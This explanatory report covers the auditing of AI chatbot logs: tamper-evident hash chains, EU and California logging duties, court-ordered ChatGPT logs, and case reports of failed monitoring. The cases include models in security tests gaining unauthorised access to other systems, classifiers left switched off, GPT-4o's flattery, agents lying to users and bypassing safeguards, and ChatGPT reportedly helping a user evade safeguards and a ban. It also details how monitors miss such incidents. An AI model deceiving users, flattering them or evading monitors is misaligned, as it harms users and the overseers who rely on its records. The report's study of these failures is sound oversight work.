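Doctronic bases its monthly reports to Utah on its own logs, so the state can learn only what those logs contain. Courts, regulators and researchers face the same limit when they examine any other chatbot after the fact.

### The contents of a usable record

Suppose a pharmacy sells a children's syrup in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other. A father asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much to give his four-year-old. He later complains that it told him 10 ml, which is correct for the weaker syrup but double the proper dose of the stronger one, which he had bought. To find out what went wrong, the pharmacy needs a record with these fields:

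| Field | Use in this case |
|---|---|
| Time | To find the conversation, and to know which product data the chatbot was using that day |
| Model version | To rerun the question, and to find other customers who used the same model |
| System prompt | To see whether the chatbot had an instruction to ask about the strength |
| Full text, as displayed | To see what the father asked and what he read |
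| Tool calls and their results | To see which leaflet the chatbot looked up and what came back |
| Classifier scores | To see whether a dose check ran, and how close the score came to the threshold |
| Reviewers' decisions | To see whether a pharmacist read the answer and let it pass |
| Access history | To see who has opened the record, and when |

The log has to record the exact model version, because a provider can update a model without changing its public name. The log can identify the system prompt by version number if the pharmacy keeps a copy of every version. A classifier score means little without the threshold that applied at the time.

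Now suppose the log has every field except the results of tool calls. The text shows that the father named the stronger syrup, that the chatbot looked up a leaflet, and that it answered 10 ml. The database may have returned the leaflet for the weaker syrup, which the model copied correctly, or the right leaflet, which the model misread. If the database was at fault, every customer who asked about the stronger syrup probably got a double dose, and the pharmacy needs to correct the database and warn them all. If the model misread the leaflet, the error may be rare and the database needs no correction.

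Asking the chatbot the same question again won't establish the cause, because someone may have corrected the database since, and the model can give a different answer each time. If the log included the missing field, staff could identify the cause in a minute and then search for every other conversation that received the wrong leaflet.

The access history mainly protects customers from curious employees. It also matters in a dispute, because the father's lawyer will want to know who could have edited the record before it was handed over.

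### Detecting changes to the log

The pharmacy has a motive to change "10 ml" to "5 ml" before the lawyer sees the record. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single character of the text produces an unrelated code. Designers of hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same code. In a chain, each code covers both the new entry and the code before it:

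hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented four-character codes in place of real ones, which are much longer:

| | Entry | Text that goes into the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, chatbot answers "10 ml" | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:15, dose check gives a score of 0.31, no flag | 7c1e and entry 2 | b940 |
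| 3 | 11:02, pharmacist opens the record | b940 and entry 3 | 2fa8 |

If someone changes the first entry to "5 ml", its hash becomes, say, d603 and no longer matches the stored 7c1e. Replacing the stored hash with d603 only moves the mismatch to entry 2, whose hash depends on 7c1e.

A person who controls the whole log can recompute all three codes and leave a chain with no mismatches. The pharmacy therefore has to give its latest hash to someone outside the company, such as an auditor. If the auditor holds 2fa8 and the rewritten log ends in 91bc, the auditor knows that somebody changed the log, even without having received any of the conversations. How often the pharmacy sends a hash also matters, because if it does so only at midnight, an employee can still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon.

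Checking a long chain is slow because an auditor verifying one old entry must recompute every link after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, repeating until one code remains at the top. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring code from each level, and the auditor uses these to recompute the top code. For 10 million conversations, this takes 24 codes, which total less than a kilobyte.

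In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with as much as 800 megabytes for an ordinary hash chain. Their design also lets an operator prove that today's log extends yesterday's. The operator can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which is useful when privacy law requires deletion.

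### Conversations missing from the log or the search

A hash chain can show that nobody altered an entry after the operator lodged the hash, but not that the log includes every conversation or that each entry was accurate when written. If a pharmacy's phone app never sends its chats to the log, for example, the chain will still pass every check.

An auditor has to test completeness in other ways, such as holding test conversations with the chatbot and looking for them in the log. If the log omits 5% of conversations at random, 60 test conversations have a 95% chance of exposing the gap. But if the omissions all come from the phone app, 60 tests through the website will not expose them. The auditor could also compare the volume of text in the log with the volume on the provider's bill, which comes from a separate system. Or the pharmacy could give each customer a receipt with the hash of their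 conversation, so that the father could prove that his chat belonged in the log.

Even if an archive is complete, a search that covers only part of it can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a case. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a test environment that should have been sealed off was connected to the internet. The company had an AI agent search about 141,000 stored transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

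Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no other incidents as severe. The gap was found because someone had to prepare the records for an outsider. These were records of tests, not customers' chats, but an operator searching for wrong doses could make the same mistake by leaving out one product or one month.

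### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act defines a system's "provider" as the organisation that puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so the provider may be a pharmacy chain rather than the maker of the underlying model.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
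| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its daily operation. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A chatbot company can largely choose which fields to log, so it could perhaps comply with a log that lacks the tool results the pharmacy needed.

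Under Article 73, a provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

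A chatbot can be high-risk under the Act because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, marking students' work, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, assessing people's credit or sorting emergency calls. Narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision, such as collecting applicants' contact details, are exempt unless the system profiles people. A chatbot can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before sale.

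The logging duty does not apply to most chatbots. Shops' customer-service bots, companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT are usually not high-risk, although users generally have to be told that they are talking to a machine. The duty probably doesn't apply to the pharmacy's chatbot either if it only repeats leaflets, but if its purpose is to calculate doses for individual patients, it may count as a medical device. An employer who turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, because this changes the system's purpose.

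Article 55 separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. It does not require them to log every conversation, and if nobody complains about a wrong dose, the maker would have nothing to report.

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as regulated products. The amendments postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems and requires the logs. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they have little to apply to until the definition takes effect. For now, European companies that keep good chatbot logs mostly do so for reasons other than these rules.

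### What California operators must report

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. The law defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the pharmacy. It could cover a general assistant that some people treat as a friend.

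Operators must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis service, and must publish the details. From 1 July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
- their procedures for detecting, removing and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts among users;
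- their procedures for preventing the chatbot from responding with content about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The reports must not contain personal information about users, and the office will publish the data. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed one. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 users who show signs of suicidal intent in a year. If one operator detects and refers 9,000 of them and the other only 2,000, the second appears to have the safer product because it reports fewer referrals, even though it missed 8,000 users. A useful audit would also sample conversations in which the system made no referral, but the law does not require operators to report on those conversations.

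### Retention limits and deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It sets no general time limit, so each company has to justify its own. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. A company with a high-risk chatbot can therefore cite a legal duty to keep the logs when a user asks it to delete a conversation. The pharmacy, which has no such duty, would need another ground for keeping the conversation, such as defending itself against the father's claim.

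An operator can reduce this conflict by storing the text separately from the chain. The chain holds the hash of each conversation, so the operator can delete the text without breaking any link. Someone could guess a short answer such as "10 ml" and check whether its hash matches, so the operator should add a long random number to the text before hashing it. If the father's receipt included that number, he could still prove that his copy of the chat was genuine after the pharmacy deleted its copy. But staff could no longer search the deleted conversations for other victims of the same error.

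The AI Act requires companies to keep only the logs they control, so a provider that discards every conversation immediately under a zero-data-retention contract has little to keep. A deployer with a high-risk chatbot would then have to record conversations in its own systems. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, so a customer would have to download them to meet the Act's six-month minimum. The deployer should also ask for the scores from any classifier the provider runs, because it cannot reconstruct them later if the provider changes the classifier.

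### Twenty million ChatGPT logs in court

Courts can override a company's normal deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no logs of theirs. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

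The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations to examine how ChatGPT used their articles, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. It drew the sample at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding business customers.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that matched. It objected to producing the whole sample, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that whole conversations reveal more about a person than single questions and answers. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing identifying details, and in December she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

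The judges found that conversations that reproduced no articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, for instance by showing what else people use ChatGPT for. They considered users' privacy adequately protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs. Stein held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive option. He also noted that users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the police had recorded.

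Even if OpenAI's figure is right, it may be a weak argument against a large sample. If 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, about 2,000 would be relevant, and a sample a hundred times smaller would contain only about 20 of them. The news organisations also needed the irrelevant conversations for a statistical reason. A search by OpenAI would have produced a count, but without the remaining conversations they could not have measured how many relevant ones the search missed, just as nobody can measure a classifier's sensitivity by reading only the conversations it flags.

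The privacy risk fell on users who had no part in the lawsuit, some of whom may still be recognisable from what they wrote, even without names and numbers. The news organisations' lawyers and experts could read more raw chatbot traffic than any academic group has described receiving, but only for the lawsuit, and they are not allowed to publish the logs.

### Researchers who saw only categories

In Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, by contrast, the researchers could publish their findings but saw only categories and counts.

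Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the terms of a pilot in which Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from Claude.ai and METR studied conversations from Claude Code. All the conversations came from individual users in April and May 2026. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it would not have covered conversations with a pharmacy's chatbot built on Claude. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, and they may differ from those who refused.

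Anthropic's staff checked every category before release and altered or removed a few in each study. They also withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading categories. That was probably the right decision, but Oxford had no conversations to check it against.

A question's wording can also lead Claude to report problems that don't exist. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow an answer such as "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions. It also warns that the category descriptions are sometimes uncharitable, partly because its prompt tells Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. These errors would make Claude look worse than it is, so they give no reason to suspect Anthropic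 of flattering itself.

The pilot produced findings that a company might not have looked for. According to Anthropic, the Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. This indicates that errors with serious consequences could arise in much of the traffic, not just in a few sensitive topics.

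To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the released categories. The group identified nobody, although it linked one category to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per category, which will protect people better but hide more of the rare behaviour. It has published all the categories except those it removed, so other researchers can reanalyse the results.

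### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

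The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published version would therefore have given readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if every statement in it was true.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on that document alone and described the review as relatively lightweight. They could judge the evidence Anthropic had included, but could not search the underlying logs for evidence it had left out or overlooked. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Much of the monitoring covers Anthropic's own use of its models, and Anthropic argues in the report that outside customers' use is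 less likely to cause catastrophic harm. The review is therefore only indirect evidence about the monitoring of public chats.

| Inspectors | What they could see | What they could not see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| News organisations' lawyers and experts | 20 million whole conversations, with identifying details removed | Business customers' chats, and anything outside the two-year window | The court restricts use of the logs to the lawsuit |
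| Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers | Categories and counts from about 250,000 conversations each | Any individual conversation, and business customers' traffic | Anthropic reviewed results for privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy |
| METR's reviewers | Anthropic's internal risk report | The underlying logs | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did not |

None of these inspectors could independently verify that the company's records were complete. OpenAI and Anthropic drew the samples themselves, and METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's description.

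Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would receive access similar to an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. If those tools include the monitoring logs, METR could search them itself and look for gaps.

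The public may not see much of what such evaluators find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's research, relied on much more internal information than the risk review had. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

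*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This problem is worse for monitoring records, which contain customers' private conversations as well as trade secrets. Without revealing any conversation, an evaluator could still publish how it drew its sample, how many conversations it read, how many faults it found and how many of those the company had already detected.

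## Case reports of monitoring that failed

Companies rarely publish how many faults their monitoring missed, so outsiders know about these faults mostly from individual cases. In each case below, the company failed to record an event, notice it, judge it correctly or act on it. The company had nearly always stored the text of the conversations.

### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. The company's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to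 the police. OpenAI decided against a referral because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

A ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some employees thought the messages could point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman said that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

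OpenAI therefore recorded and noticed the conversations, and at least some of its staff recognised the danger, but the company failed when it had to act. Better-trained reviewers might not have changed the outcome, because a user who names no place or date can easily fail to meet the rule's standard.

OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who may pose an imminent risk even if they do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account to the police. That is a weak test of the new criteria, since a company that rewrites a rule after a disaster will make sure the new version covers it. For a stronger test, OpenAI could mix this account into a random sample of older banned accounts and see which ones reviewers refer when they are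 not told what happened next.

O’Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the criteria may have changed before the shooting. In the letter, O’Leary did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already closed. If the looser criteria were in force by the end of 2025, such a review might have led to a police referral before the shooting, though nobody can know whether the police would then have prevented it.

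A looser rule also sends more harmless people to the police. As an invented example, suppose that reviewers see 5,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and that five of these users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule might report 50 users, including one future attacker, while a looser rule might report 1,000, including four. The looser rule would catch three more attackers but also report 947 more harmless people. O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot estimate the real numbers.

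The ban did not stop the attacker from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed a second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, so it evidently had enough information to find it once it knew whom to look for. O'Leary did not say whether a classifier had flagged the second account for violence. If one had, the company failed to connect two warnings about the same person. A ban can even weaken monitoring if the company cannot recognise people who come back, because reviewers of the new account won't see the history that made the old one alarming.

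In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as details of the attacker's conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the article alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker on getting around its safeguards but does not describe its sources. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly helped the attacker avoid another ban, and that OpenAI faces multiple lawsuits. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported that the journalist was still seeking answers from OpenAI.

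If the article is accurate, the checks that run during a conversation failed as well. Outsiders cannot yet judge the reviewers' decision fairly, because they do not know which messages the reviewers read. The lawsuits may eventually produce records that show this.

### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic uses contractors, hired through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on the contractors' traffic until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, puts the scale at about 50,000 people and around 133 million exchanges.

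The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer and Anthropic's staff had almost no chance of noticing the problem. The company still had the raw transcripts, but anyone who looked only at the flags could not have told this platform from one where nobody had asked about weapons.

The absence of flags could have been a warning. Some contractors did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers to test the model. A later scan flagged 378 transcripts of this work, about 34 a month. If Anthropic had expected roughly that many, a month with none would have looked wrong. A simpler check is to send a harmful test message through every route into the model and confirm that a flag arrives each time. Staff would need to repeat the test whenever someone changes the settings.

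To find out what it had missed, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source | Flagged | Transcripts staff reportedly read |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | 0 |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
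| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The 62 transcripts are the strongest part of this evidence because staff read all of them. The red-teaming sample is much weaker. Even if all 30 transcripts in it were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning, with 95% confidence. Reading the remaining 348 would have taken 58 hours at ten minutes each. A malicious person would also have had the best cover among the red-teamers. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the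 access they needed.

Reading the transcripts might not have shown whether the request was genuine, because a real request for help with a weapon can look exactly like a good exercise. Staff would also have needed to know what task the contractor had been given and whether the conversation went beyond it.

The scan could also have missed serious attempts. If it had a 50% chance of flagging each one, the chance of it missing all of four attempts would be about 6%, so a scan that flags none is compatible with as many as four. If the chance of flagging each were 80%, the same result would be compatible with only one. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but they might not be, because a careful person could escape the scan each time by phrasing every request as routine coursework. They could also spread their questions over many short conversations, which is how Anthropic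 has itself argued that sophisticated misuse works, so the shortness of the conversations is only mildly reassuring.

A random sample of unflagged transcripts would almost certainly have contained no attempts, so a better test would be to insert invented attempts, written by people who had not designed the scan, and count how many the scan flagged.

Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In its previous risk report, in February 2026, the company had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. Mowshowitz agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main concern, and points out that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

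The longer each gap lasts, the more gaps a company is likely to have open at once. If Anthropic created one such gap a year and took 11 months to find each, it would have an average of 0.9 open at a time (1 × 11/12). If it found each one within two weeks, the average would be about 0.04. Testing every route regularly would therefore greatly reduce the risk, even if staff made as many mistakes as before.

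### A flattering update that tested well

A company can also have evidence of a problem before a release and give it too little weight. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

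Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve releases checked for it. The managers gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease and released the update, a judgement OpenAI later called wrong.

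A larger A/B test would not have helped, because users may prefer the new model for its flattery. A larger sample would only make the company more certain that a majority prefer it. If 52% of users prefer the new model, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 users, which is too wide to confirm a majority, and 0.1 points with a million, which is narrow enough. Anthropic later found the same problem in its own user ratings: conversations that could distort users' beliefs received more thumbs-up than average.

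The testers' unease would have been worth acting on even if such feelings are usually wrong. If a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a delay to investigate, then by the formula for handing over doubtful answers, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. To learn how often testers' doubts are justified, a company would have to record them for every release and compare them with what happened afterwards.

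OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company recovered within days because the flattery was common and easy to see. Users noticed it within a few messages, and many posted examples online. If it had appeared only in conversations with people who had delusions, it could have lasted much longer.

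OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and spot checks.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its approval process.
- It would let some users volunteer to try new versions and comment on them before release.
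- It would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

Blocking a release over unmeasured concerns addresses the error most directly, because it makes testers' doubts a formal part of the decision. A test for sycophancy will catch that fault if it returns, but will miss faults that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's later method of simulating a release on real conversations has the same limit, since its classifiers count only the behaviours researchers chose in advance.

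### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for security tests that had accidentally reached the internet shows how long incidents can go unnoticed in stored records and how hard it is to be sure of finding them all.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | The earliest known incident occurs |
| April 2026 | The earliest of three other incidents occurs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a similar failure |
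| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own transcripts |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes the three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

The April incident went unnoticed for about three months, and the January one for about seven. Detection failed, and a search began only after another company's disclosure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

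Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the tests and who was responsible for reading them, and complained that Anthropic had not answered. A network log records which outside computers a system contacts. These tests should have had no internet connection, so a single outside contact would have been enough to show that something was wrong, without anyone reading a transcript.

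Monitoring can still fail after it detects a problem if nobody acts on it. In a report on its own incident, cited in Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledged that a team had observed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI disclosed the failure almost two months after the team's observation.

The first search missed the January incident because it did not include every test that had reached the internet. Anthropic attributes this to relying on an agent for the search, which it did because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

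The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and depended much less on guesses about which tests had reached the internet. It included every transcript from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. It also included training tasks, logs of agents that had worked under other agents, and many tests unrelated to security. The first scan looked for signs such as web addresses and passed about 1 in 52 transcripts on to Claude.

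The first scan was needed to keep the cost down. At the 2024 price of running Clio on ordinary chats, reading all 481 million transcripts would cost about $236,000, and probably far more because an agent's transcript can cover many hours of work. But Claude never reviewed 472 million of the transcripts, so it would have missed any incident that left no recognisable address in its transcript.

The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A search that detected only 47% of incidents would have had a 5% chance of finding all four, so the actual sensitivity is probably higher. This estimate assumes that unknown incidents resemble the known ones. All four came from tests built by the same outside company, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so the search may miss more incidents of other kinds.

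Claude's judgement is another possible weakness. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely, monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed one of them. Based on that reasoning, they treated the test as only a simulation. The large search did find this incident, so its reviewer was not misled. Still, a monitor that relies on a model's account can repeat the model's mistakes.

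Random sampling would add little here, because even if reviewers found no incidents in 3,000 transcripts, there could still be about 472,000 among the unreviewed ones. Anthropic would learn more by comparing the transcripts with network logs, if it has them, or by running a second scan for different signs and checking whether it finds anything new.

### Failures that outsiders report

People outside a company often notice failures that its monitoring has missed. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained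 the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Researchers can also look for outside reports systematically. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. They worked in four stages:

1. They collected posts that matched combinations of search terms, such as the name of a model and a word related to scheming. Each post had to contain an image or a link to a shared conversation.
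2. They screened out posts that did not appear to report an incident.
3. They scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence, and kept those that scored at least 5.
4. They merged posts about the same incident and analysed the results.

Researchers identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction, in more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. They found no catastrophic incidents, but some agents had lied to users or bypassed safeguards. Researchers had previously seen some of this behaviour only in experiments.

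Public posts have some advantages over a company's own monitoring. They cover every company's models, and researchers can read them without permission. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that posts can appear within minutes, while public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories and may take weeks or months to add a case. Public posts can also prompt a remedy. The software company Replit updated its agent after a user reported on X that it had misbehaved.

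Conversations shared through a chatbot's own link are more reliable evidence than screenshots, because users cannot edit the text. A screenshot may be fake or leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for the behaviour. But screenshots can show what an agent did on someone's computer, which a shared conversation usually cannot.

The 698 incidents make up about 0.4% of the transcripts collected, but this is not the prevalence of scheming. The researchers had searched for posts about scheming, so the share would change if they used different words. The number of incidents they find depends on several quantities that nobody knows:

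incidents found = conversations × rate × share noticed × share posted × share found by the search

Suppose 1 in every 100,000 conversations contains an incident. A billion conversations would then contain 10,000 incidents. If users notice 10% of these and post about 2% of those they notice, 20 will appear online, and a search that finds half of them will find 10. If incidents were ten times rarer but users were ten times as likely to post about the ones they noticed, the search would still find 10.

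These shares also depend on the kind of fault. X has many users who work with AI or worry about its safety, and they are more likely than most people to recognise scheming and post about it. People will notice immediately if an agent deletes their files, but they may never notice if it conceals what it did. This is a serious problem for a study of scheming, because the most successful cases are the hardest to find.

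Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 between the start and end of the study, while posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7. This makes it less likely that growing public interest explains the whole increase, but growing use of AI agents could still explain it. If people used agents three times as much by March, incidents would have become only about 1.6 times as common per use, and even that increase could reflect a greater willingness to post evidence. A provider could resolve much of this uncertainty by counting the same behaviour in a random sample of its own traffic.

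### From cases to rates

A single case can disprove a general claim, as one unchecked platform would disprove a company's claim that its classifiers check all traffic. A detailed case report also explains how the failure happened, so other companies can look for the same fault. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly for this reason. For example, any company that uses contractors can now check whether their traffic carries a setting that turns off its safeguards, even if it doesn't know how common the problem is elsewhere.

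Case reports do not show how often monitoring fails, because nobody counts the times the same decision turned out well. OpenAI has presumably banned other users for describing violence and not reported them to the police, and most of those users may have hurt nobody. Testers may also have had doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Without counts of such cases, it is impossible to tell whether a bad outcome came from a poor rule or from a reasonable rule that failed once.

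The selection of cases is also biased in both directions. Journalists report a shooting that followed a decision not to call the police, but they rarely hear about an attack that a referral prevented, so monitoring looks worse than it is. Undiscovered failures are missing too, which makes it look better, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Comparisons between companies are especially misleading. Anthropic appears in several of these cases partly because it publishes long reports about its own mistakes. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by their known failures would penalise the ones that disclose most and give them a reason to disclose less.

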